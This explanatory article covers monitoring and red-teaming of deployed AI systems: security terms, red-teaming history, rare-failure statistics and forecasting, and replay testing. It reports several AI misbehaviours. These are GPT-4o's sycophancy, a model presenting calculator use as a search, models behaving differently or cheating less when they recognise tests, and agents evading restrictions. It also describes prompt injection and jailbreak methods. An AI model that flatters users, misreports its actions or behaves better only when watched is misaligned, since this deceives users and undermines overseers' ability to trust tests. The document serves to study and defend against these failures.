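# Monitoring and red-teaming AI systems after release, and what they borrow from computer security

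## What are monitoring and red-teaming, and where did they come from?

Monitoring and red-teaming are two ways of finding out how an AI system fails once people have started to use it. Monitoring means measuring the system during ordinary use. Red-teaming means attacking it on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before someone else does. Software companies were monitoring their products in operation long before chatbots existed, and red-teaming spread from the military to computer security before AI developers took it up.

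### The system around the model

A *model* is the trained program at the core of an AI product. In a chatbot, it is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Customers almost never use a model on its own. An airline building a customer-service chatbot, for example, writes a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation ("be polite, follow the refund policy, discuss nothing but travel"). It also connects the model to documents on fares and baggage, the customer's bookings, and tools that change flights or issue refunds. Filters check the inputs and outputs. Together, these parts make up the *AI system*, which is also an *agent* because it can act through its tools.

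Companies are responsible for the whole system, whichever part of it went wrong. In 2024, Air Canada lost a case over an incorrect claim by its customer-support chatbot. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) cites the case to explain why business customers want chatbots that do not make things up. An agent with a refund tool could mistakenly promise a refund and also pay it.

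Testing the model alone cannot show whether such a system is safe. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that secure parts can interact in ways that leave the whole system open to attack. Insecure parts can also make up a secure system if they have the right controls around them.

### Watching and provoking

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "post-deployment" as the time after a system goes into at least partial operation. That definition covers limited trials and systems that a developer runs only for its own staff. The report defines "monitoring" as any kind of measurement, continuous or not, and sorts it into six categories, from whether the system still works as intended to whether it benefits people on a large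 scale. For the airline, monitoring might mean keeping records of conversations, counting refunds per day, having staff check a sample of replies, and reading the complaints.

In security, a red team is a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. NIST's glossary entry for *red team* also gives its purpose, which is to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. The airline's red team might pose as dishonest customers and try to talk the agent into refunds they aren't owed.

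Monitoring shows how people actually use a system and how common each kind of use is, but it catches only the failures that happen to occur and that someone thought to record. A red team can produce a failure before any user encounters it, though this doesn't show how often the failure will occur in real use.

Monitoring and red-teaming inform each other. Suppose the airline's records show a cluster of refunds to new accounts, all after unusually long conversations. The red team can reproduce the attack, vary it, and find which part of the system fails. The airline then repairs that part and sets an alert for the variants. Sinha and colleagues similarly advise red teams to build profiles of likely attackers from *telemetry*, the records that a running system produces, and to update those profiles often. Rao and colleagues describe using monitoring results to revise a system's design and the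 tests that precede its next release. A system still needs monitoring even if it was thoroughly red-teamed before launch because, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, threats and users' behaviour keep changing.

### Terms from computer security

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security, and the airline example can illustrate most of it. If the refund tool pays out on any valid booking number without checking who is asking, it has a *vulnerability*, a weakness that someone could exploit. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, an entry in a guide to handling vulnerability reports, defines the term as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, including an unwritten one. The refund tool's weakness therefore counts even if the airline never wrote down a rule against refunding strangers.

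An *exploit* is a tool or method for using a vulnerability, such as a script that feeds the agent other people's booking numbers. A *patch* is a change that removes the vulnerability from a system already in use. For example, a patch could make the tool check that the booking belongs to the person logged in. Brooklyn College's *Information Security*, a short list of definitions, also counts changes that only reduce a vulnerability. *Flaw* is a broader term than vulnerability and covers any condition in an AI system that leads to harmful or unwanted behaviour, with or without an attacker. An agent that misstates the refund policy to honest customers has a flaw even if no one could profit from it. An *incident* is an event in which a flaw or an attack causes harm or comes close to it.

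A *threat model* describes who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. The airline would need one threat model for a fraudster with an ordinary customer account and a weekend to spend on the attack, and another for an employee who can edit the system prompt.

In a *penetration test*, testers try to get around the security features of a particular system, usually under set constraints. The line between this and red-teaming is blurry in practice. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by starting point: red-teamers model an adversary and map the weaknesses that adversary would care about, while penetration testers look for weaknesses in the system they have been given. Both exercises are preceded by an agreement called the *rules of engagement*. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* entry stresses that this agreement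 gives testers the authority to carry out defined activities without asking again. The agreement also sets limits. The airline, for example, might allow attacks on the refund tool from dummy accounts but forbid anything that touches a real customer's money.

Outsiders find weaknesses too. Under *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the finder reports the weakness privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed time. A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay people who send in such reports.

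*Defence in depth* means putting several different barriers in an attacker's way, on the assumption that some will fail. The airline could filter incoming messages, cap the size of automatic refunds, send larger ones to a human, and raise an alarm when the daily total jumps. If a malicious message gets past the filter, the cap still limits the automatic refund.

Two kinds of attack are specific to AI systems built on language models. The first is a *jailbreak*, an input that gets the model to do what its *guardrails* forbid. Guardrails are rules, filters or classifiers that developers add to a model, meant to stop it from producing or doing something forbidden. (A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, here usually "harmful" and "harmless".) In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person typing, who might present a forbidden request as a scene from a play.

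In a *prompt injection*, the person typing is more often the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read, such as a web page, an email or an attached document, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. For example, a customer forwards a hotel's confirmation email to the agent, and the email contains a line in white text telling the agent to send the customer's booking history to an outside address. Such attacks are possible because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted material joined into one text. In the glossary to its guide to attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) bases its definition of prompt injection on this joining. It uses the term for a broader family of attacks and calls the hidden-email kind *indirect*.

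### From war games to chatbots

The models in this history are far weaker than today's. The US military coined "red team" for members of its own forces who played the enemy in exercises, and Gillespie and colleagues attribute the colour to the Soviet Union, the enemy at the time. Majumdar and colleagues trace it further back, to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for its opponent. They say the US National Security Agency brought the practice to computers in the 1980s, with teams that probed the security of classified systems. In the 1990s, hired "tiger teams" did similar work for other organisations. Later exercises also included breaking into buildings and tricking employees, since real intruders did both.

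Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay was an early case of users finding an AI system's weaknesses before its developer did. Microsoft withdrew it within about a day of its release in 2016, after hostile users had provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and states might abuse AI, judged red-teaming of AI to be generally beneficial and named two areas suited to it: AI in cyber attack and defence, and inputs crafted to fool machine-learning systems.

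Researchers had already paid people to provoke chatbots in 2021, but the first publications to present the red-teaming of language models under that name, and at scale, date from 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) called the earlier work manual red-teaming and set out to automate it. Working at the AI company DeepMind, they had one language model write questions, put the questions to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Half a million questions generated from a one-line prompt produced 18,444 offensive replies, an *attack success rate* (the share of attempts that achieve a stated goal) of 3.7%. When the researchers trained the questioning model by rewarding it for drawing offensive replies, its rate rose above 40% at the most aggressive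 setting. A high success rate can come from finding the same weakness repeatedly, however, and 78% of the questions at that setting contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked so well.

Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described a large manual red-teaming project at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers recruited 324 online workers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with an assistant and "make the AI behave badly". At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a model that scores harmlessness, then used that model to build safer assistants. They counted updating the model after probing it as part of red-teaming. They published all 38,961 attacks, but around 50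 of the workers produced about 80% of them, so the attackers were less varied than the total suggests.

A public red-teaming event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House, Mislove (2023) called it the first public red-teaming assessment of language models. According to the organisers' figures in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Challenges included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a fake credit card number.

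Rao and colleagues trace monitoring to DevOps and MLOps. DevOps, which had taken shape by 2008, is a way of running software development and operation as one continuous process. MLOps later applied the same practices to machine learning. Rao and colleagues add that these tools supply only a small part of what advanced AI systems need.

### What counts as AI red-teaming

At DEF CON, participants typed messages to chatbots, which few security professionals would have recognised as red-teaming. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objected soon afterwards that "prompt hacking" was more like stress-testing software than imitating a real attack, that it left out every AI system that does not take written input, and that it neglected ordinary crimes such as stealing the model. After the 2024 conference, CSET (2024) reported that "AI red-teaming" had widely become shorthand for "prompt-based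 adversarial testing".

Official definitions had also loosened, making the imitation of an adversary optional in AI red-teaming, though it is the purpose of red-teaming in the security definition. A US executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, described AI red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, "most often" by teams using adversarial methods. NIST's 2025 glossary keeps almost the same wording.

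Practitioners are divided in the same way. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, people at firms that red-team under contract described their work as adversarial simulation, while a risk-management expert described red-teaming as testing in advance to keep the AI from outputting harmful content. Although an attacker needs only one way in, AI red-teamers mainly aim for *coverage*, a view of all the harms a system could cause, as *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) observes.

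Feffer and colleagues examined six well-known red-teaming exercises and found no agreement on goals, on who should take part, or on what to publish. They concluded that offering red-teaming as the answer to every AI risk verges on "security theater", a show of safety rather than actual safety. Sinha and colleagues found a clear split between AI red-teaming and red-teaming in computer security when they compared published work. No team in 99 papers on AI red-teaming reported scanning a system or exploiting its ordinary software, and no team in 69 papers on computer security red-teaming attacked an AI component. Company practice may well be broader than the published work. CSET noted in 2023 that Google's red team also tried to copy models and to plant hidden triggers in them.

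Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming to merge with security red-teaming. Their opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software, that it needs its own disclosure centres and bounty programmes, and that security's habits would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing fast. The case for merging looks stronger for deliberate attacks, since someone trying to steal refunds will take whichever route is easier, fooling the model or exploiting a poorly secured tool. Merging would help less with a failure like Air Canada's, where there was no attacker to imitate.

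## Why does testing before release miss failures?

Testing before release misses failures for four reasons. Developers run far fewer tests than the number of times people will use the system, so rare failures may never come up. People use the system in ways that the tests did not cover. Changes that each looked harmless can cause failures when combined. Some models also detect tests, which can change how they behave. More tests of the same kind help find rare failures but do little about the other three problems.

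### Small samples and rare failures

Suppose an assistant has 10 million conversations a day, and its developer ran 1,000 test conversations before release without a single failure. If the true failure rate is p, each test passes with probability 1 − p, and all 1,000 pass with probability (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 0.003, or 0.3%. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so 0.3% is the *95% upper bound* on the failure rate. A rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures a day.

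The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 clean tests cannot show that. For n clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. To lower that bound to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million clean tests, equal to three days of real traffic.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that the developer notices every failure in them. If the tests are easier than real use, or if the grading misses some failures, the daily number could be well above 30,000.

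*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur noticeably often once the public is using a model. Researchers are increasingly studying rare events for this reason.

Testing each prompt only once can also miss failures. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). They first took one reply per request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful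 reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share of requests with a harmful reply rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Some of this increase could come from grading errors. Another model judged the replies, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of the requests as having produced harm at least once. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies. Repeated sampling also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples each.

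Drawing 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduced it with *importance sampling*. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the altered model, and then weighted each reply to correct for how much more likely the alteration had made it. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

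### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A developer could also use a small test to predict what will happen in a much larger deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to do this even if no test has produced a failure.

A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries has an elicitation probability of 0.0001. A model will almost certainly pass a single test with that prompt, but the probability includes the small risk of failure that a pass mark leaves out.

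The probabilities for individual prompts add up to a risk for the whole deployment. If prompt i has elicitation probability pᵢ, its reply is harmless with probability 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying these terms for all n prompts gives the chance that every reply is harmless, so the chance of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call the *aggregate risk*, is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

With 10,000 prompts at 0.0001 each, the aggregate risk is about 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

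The developer cannot measure pᵢ for prompts that no one has written yet. Much of the risk usually comes from the few worst prompts, and a large deployment will probably include worse ones than any in the test. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how bad the worst prompts will get as the number of prompts grows:

1. They convert each test prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
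2. They take the ten highest scores. For each one, they estimate S(ψ), the share of all prompts that would score higher.
3. They fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, through these ten points. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line at the top end of many distributions.
4. In a deployment of n prompts, they expect the highest score to be around the point where S(ψ) = 1/n. Extending the line to that point gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which they convert back into a probability.

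The straight line means that, when probabilities are written as powers of ten, each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the method predicts 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. If the worst of 1,000 test prompts worked once in 10,000 tries, the developer should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts in deployment to work about once in 60.

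To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate from a model's word probabilities without sampling. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, before their training as assistants. They then used small sets of prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a separate, much larger set was to produce the harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

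They also compared the method with a simpler *log-normal* baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Test prompts | Average error, top-ten line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 100 to 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
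| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 100 | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 1,000 | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

In the worst-prompt experiments, which made forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, the top-ten line underestimated the value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a system look safer than it is.

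An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Since 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these misses made little absolute difference, and the average gap between the forecast and the true probability was below 0.02. The method is more useful for warning that a risk is growing than for measuring it.

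In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of the instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its tries.

The method depends on the test prompts coming from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and on the line staying straight far beyond the test data. It uses only ten scores, so an unusual test set can skew the result. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most 1,000 times larger than their tests, while popular assistants receive billions of prompts. They did not simulate attackers who adjust their prompts after seeing the model's replies, as real attackers do.

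Later work found that these assumptions can fail on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among another 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. Jones and colleagues' prompts may have been easier to extrapolate from because, for each substance, the same model generated them all from the same instruction, while real users' prompts are more varied.

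Testing before release is most likely to miss failures that only rare prompts cause. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to answer a request that it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that forecasts from common prompts can't work if a model's behaviour on those prompts does little to predict its behaviour on rare ones. They propose training the model until its worst failures follow the trend that the forecast assumes. In a toy task where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On toxic prompts, the typical improvement for the model they trained was a factor of 3.3.

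Other researchers are trying to measure rare failures more directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates for individual rare events, which could be used in Jones and colleagues' forecast. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts from a specified distribution lead to a severe behaviour, without access to the model's internals. With both methods, the developer must still decide which distribution of prompts to assume.

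### When real use differs from the tests

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a developer tested a system on and those it receives in use. Suppose the airline from the previous section tests its customer-service agent on last spring's questions, which are mostly about baggage and seat changes. In December, a storm cancels 300 flights, and thousands of stranded customers ask about hotels, compensation and connections with other airlines. Testing the agent on another 10,000 questions from last spring would have done little to prepare it for these questions.

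Test prompts differ from real use partly because developers often choose ones that are difficult or have caused failures before. Like a red team's attacks, such prompts don't show how often something will go wrong in ordinary use. Testing also misses failures that no one thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that these "unknown unknowns" inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

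One response is to build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and remove identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the new replies show each kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers use these rates as their forecast. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

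They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the method they used included a change made after GPT-5.4's release.

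The replay method was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared it with the company's usual set of difficult prompts on 13 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The replay method got the direction right in 12 cases, while the difficult prompts got it right in 7. The replay method's forecast rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5.

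Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model took much less work than the replay method and predicted about as well overall. The replay method was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and less accurate for the other 9, and it had no advantage on the researchers' main statistical measure. In the 11 cases where rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replay method was more accurate in 8. These cases matter most for a release decision, but a developer doesn't know in advance which ones they will be.

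The largest miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers later ran their automated search for new misbehaviour on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared. The search found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have used the method to catch it before the release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one, fairly common behaviour.

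Williams and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from distribution shift. They had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, which removed the shift in users' messages, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the replay software. Most of the largest errors came from the software. With perfect software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the shift was modest for ordinary chats over a few months. The sample left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, where use may change faster.

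Older conversations gave worse forecasts. When the researchers replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ones. OpenAI says even recent conversations could be a poor guide after a major product change, a new tool, a much more capable model, world news, or a change of season.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions that depend on files and websites as they were that day. Letting an unreleased model repeat these actions on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past responses. A judge model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50%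 expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked this extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 10 million conversations a day, with only one reply in each, a behaviour at that threshold would still occur 50 times a day.

### The GPT-4o update: good results and the wrong tests

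In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update got through testing.

OpenAI builds such updates from many small adjustments. It tests these separately, combines them into one model and tests that model before release. This update included changes that had each looked beneficial alone and were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data.

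In one change, OpenAI added a *reward signal*, a score used in training to rate a model's replies, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so how much each one contributed is uncertain.

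Testing every combination is impractical, since ten adjustments make 45 possible pairs and more than 1,000 possible combinations. But OpenAI did test the combination it planned to release. The *offline evaluations*, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked fine. The *A/B test*, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, also looked fine, and people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

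The A/B test was a weak check on this problem because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its own guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The model's metrics were good, and the company released it despite a few testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

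The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

More tests of the same kind would not have prevented this. People noticed the sycophancy within days, so it was common enough that even a small test for it could probably have found it. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

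Software teams often limit the damage from such surprises by releasing in stages. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on software engineering for AI, describes two common stages that come before or run alongside an A/B test. In a *shadow deployment*, the new model answers real requests, but users see only the old model's answers. In a *canary release*, a small share of users get the new model while engineers compare its quality, speed and cost with the old one's. These stages expose a model to real inputs early, but they can reveal a problem like GPT-4o's only if someone measures the behaviour that has gone wrong.

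### Models that recognise tests

A test is useful only if the system behaves the same way when people use it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model is more careful whenever it recognises a test, a perfect record may show only how it behaves in tests.

Suppose the assistant in the earlier example recognises 989 of its 1,000 tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, whatever it would do in real use. Only the other 11 tests provide evidence about real use, and if all 11 are clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 24%, instead of 0.3%. More tests of the same recognisable kind would barely lower that bound. This is a worst case, since models don't always behave differently when they recognise a test.

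Models are very good at distinguishing tests from real use when prompted to. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

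A model may be able to recognise a test when asked, yet not think about being tested unprompted. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether it had such thoughts. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This figure does not measure how often the model then acted differently.

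How often a model's written reasoning mentions being in a safety test depends heavily on the kind of test. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned it in 26.8% of tests for *scheming*, which means secretly working against the developer's wishes, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Developers who search a model's written reasoning for signs of awareness may therefore miss most of it.

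Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model was aware of being tested but did not say so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the results from Anthropic's safety documentation. In 43% of the test conversations, the investigation linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about what those choices were, so readers cannot tell whether the tests made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

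In one small experiment, a model cheated much less often when told that its task was part of a benchmark. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task they could cheat on, and in some runs added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task.

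Larger-scale evidence from OpenAI points the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction if it was wrong. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might try to get around a restriction that it would respect in real use.

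Evaluation awareness can therefore make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so developers cannot correct for it by assuming that real behaviour will be worse. Replaying real conversations avoids much of the problem. When Williams and colleagues simulated conversations this way, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones. But the most serious failures involve situations that rarely occur in ordinary conversations, so developers still have to stage them, and GPT-5.2 recognised 99.99% of the study's staged scheming scenarios as tests.

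## Can any fixed set of guardrails be enough?

Developers often respond to a failure by adding a guardrail against it. If some fixed set of guardrails blocked every attack, they could stop looking for new ones. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every attack, and presented it as a reason to keep monitoring and updating AI systems. The advice is sensible, but the proof does not support it. Other theorems show that no guardrail can enforce certain rules perfectly. They don't establish how often guardrails fail in practice, or whether defenders can make attacks take too much time or money to be worth attempting.

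### Vassilev's theorem

The proof appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), an article in IEEE Security & Privacy by a senior scientist at NIST. It follows Gregory Chaitin's 1974 method for proving a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a machine can list, and that is rich enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable.

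Vassilev's preprint defines a *policy* as a division of prompts into acceptable ones, which the system processes, and unacceptable ones, which it blocks. It defines a *checker* as a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. Guardrails count as checkers. According to the main theorem, for every checker there is some true statement about the blocked prompts that it will not accept, whatever proof it receives.

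The statement is about the length of computer programs. A program that prints "refund" a million times can be very short, while one that prints a million random letters has to contain nearly all of them. The length of the shortest program that prints a text is the text's *Kolmogorov complexity*. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026), a paper on AI and cryptography, explains that no algorithm can compute it for every text.

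The proof has five steps:

1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that prints prompt x is longer than n".
2. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each prints at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
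3. Suppose the checker accepts a proof of the statement for at least one blocked prompt. A search program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a pair, and print the prompt.
4. This search program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it contains only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is a million, that is 20 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n.
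5. A program shorter than n has now printed a prompt that no such program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any prompt.

The argument works up to this point. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but this does not follow. The checker cannot verify a statement about the length of a program, which is different from judging whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the shortest program that prints the request.

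The prompts in the proof are also ones that the policy already blocks. The preprint puts the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks" into a single set, so its definitions don't account for a jailbreak that gets through. The search in step 3 assumes that a program can identify the blocked prompts.

All five steps apply to a system that refuses every prompt, so that system has true statements that its checker cannot verify. Yet no attack can get through it, so the theorem does not imply that every policy lets some attack through.

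Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so Vassilev gives a second proof for a finite set of prompts. This proof has a further problem in one of its two cases, where short programs can print every blocked prompt, so the statement about program length is false for all of them. The preprint counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker accepts no proof of the statement. But the theorem is about true statements that have no proof, and a false statement shouldn't have a proof anyway. A different choice of n might avoid this case, but the result would still be about program length.

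The preprint's abstract described the work as extending Gödel's theorem to AI. The abstract of Vassilev's published article does not mention Gödel, although NIST's announcement relies heavily on the comparison.

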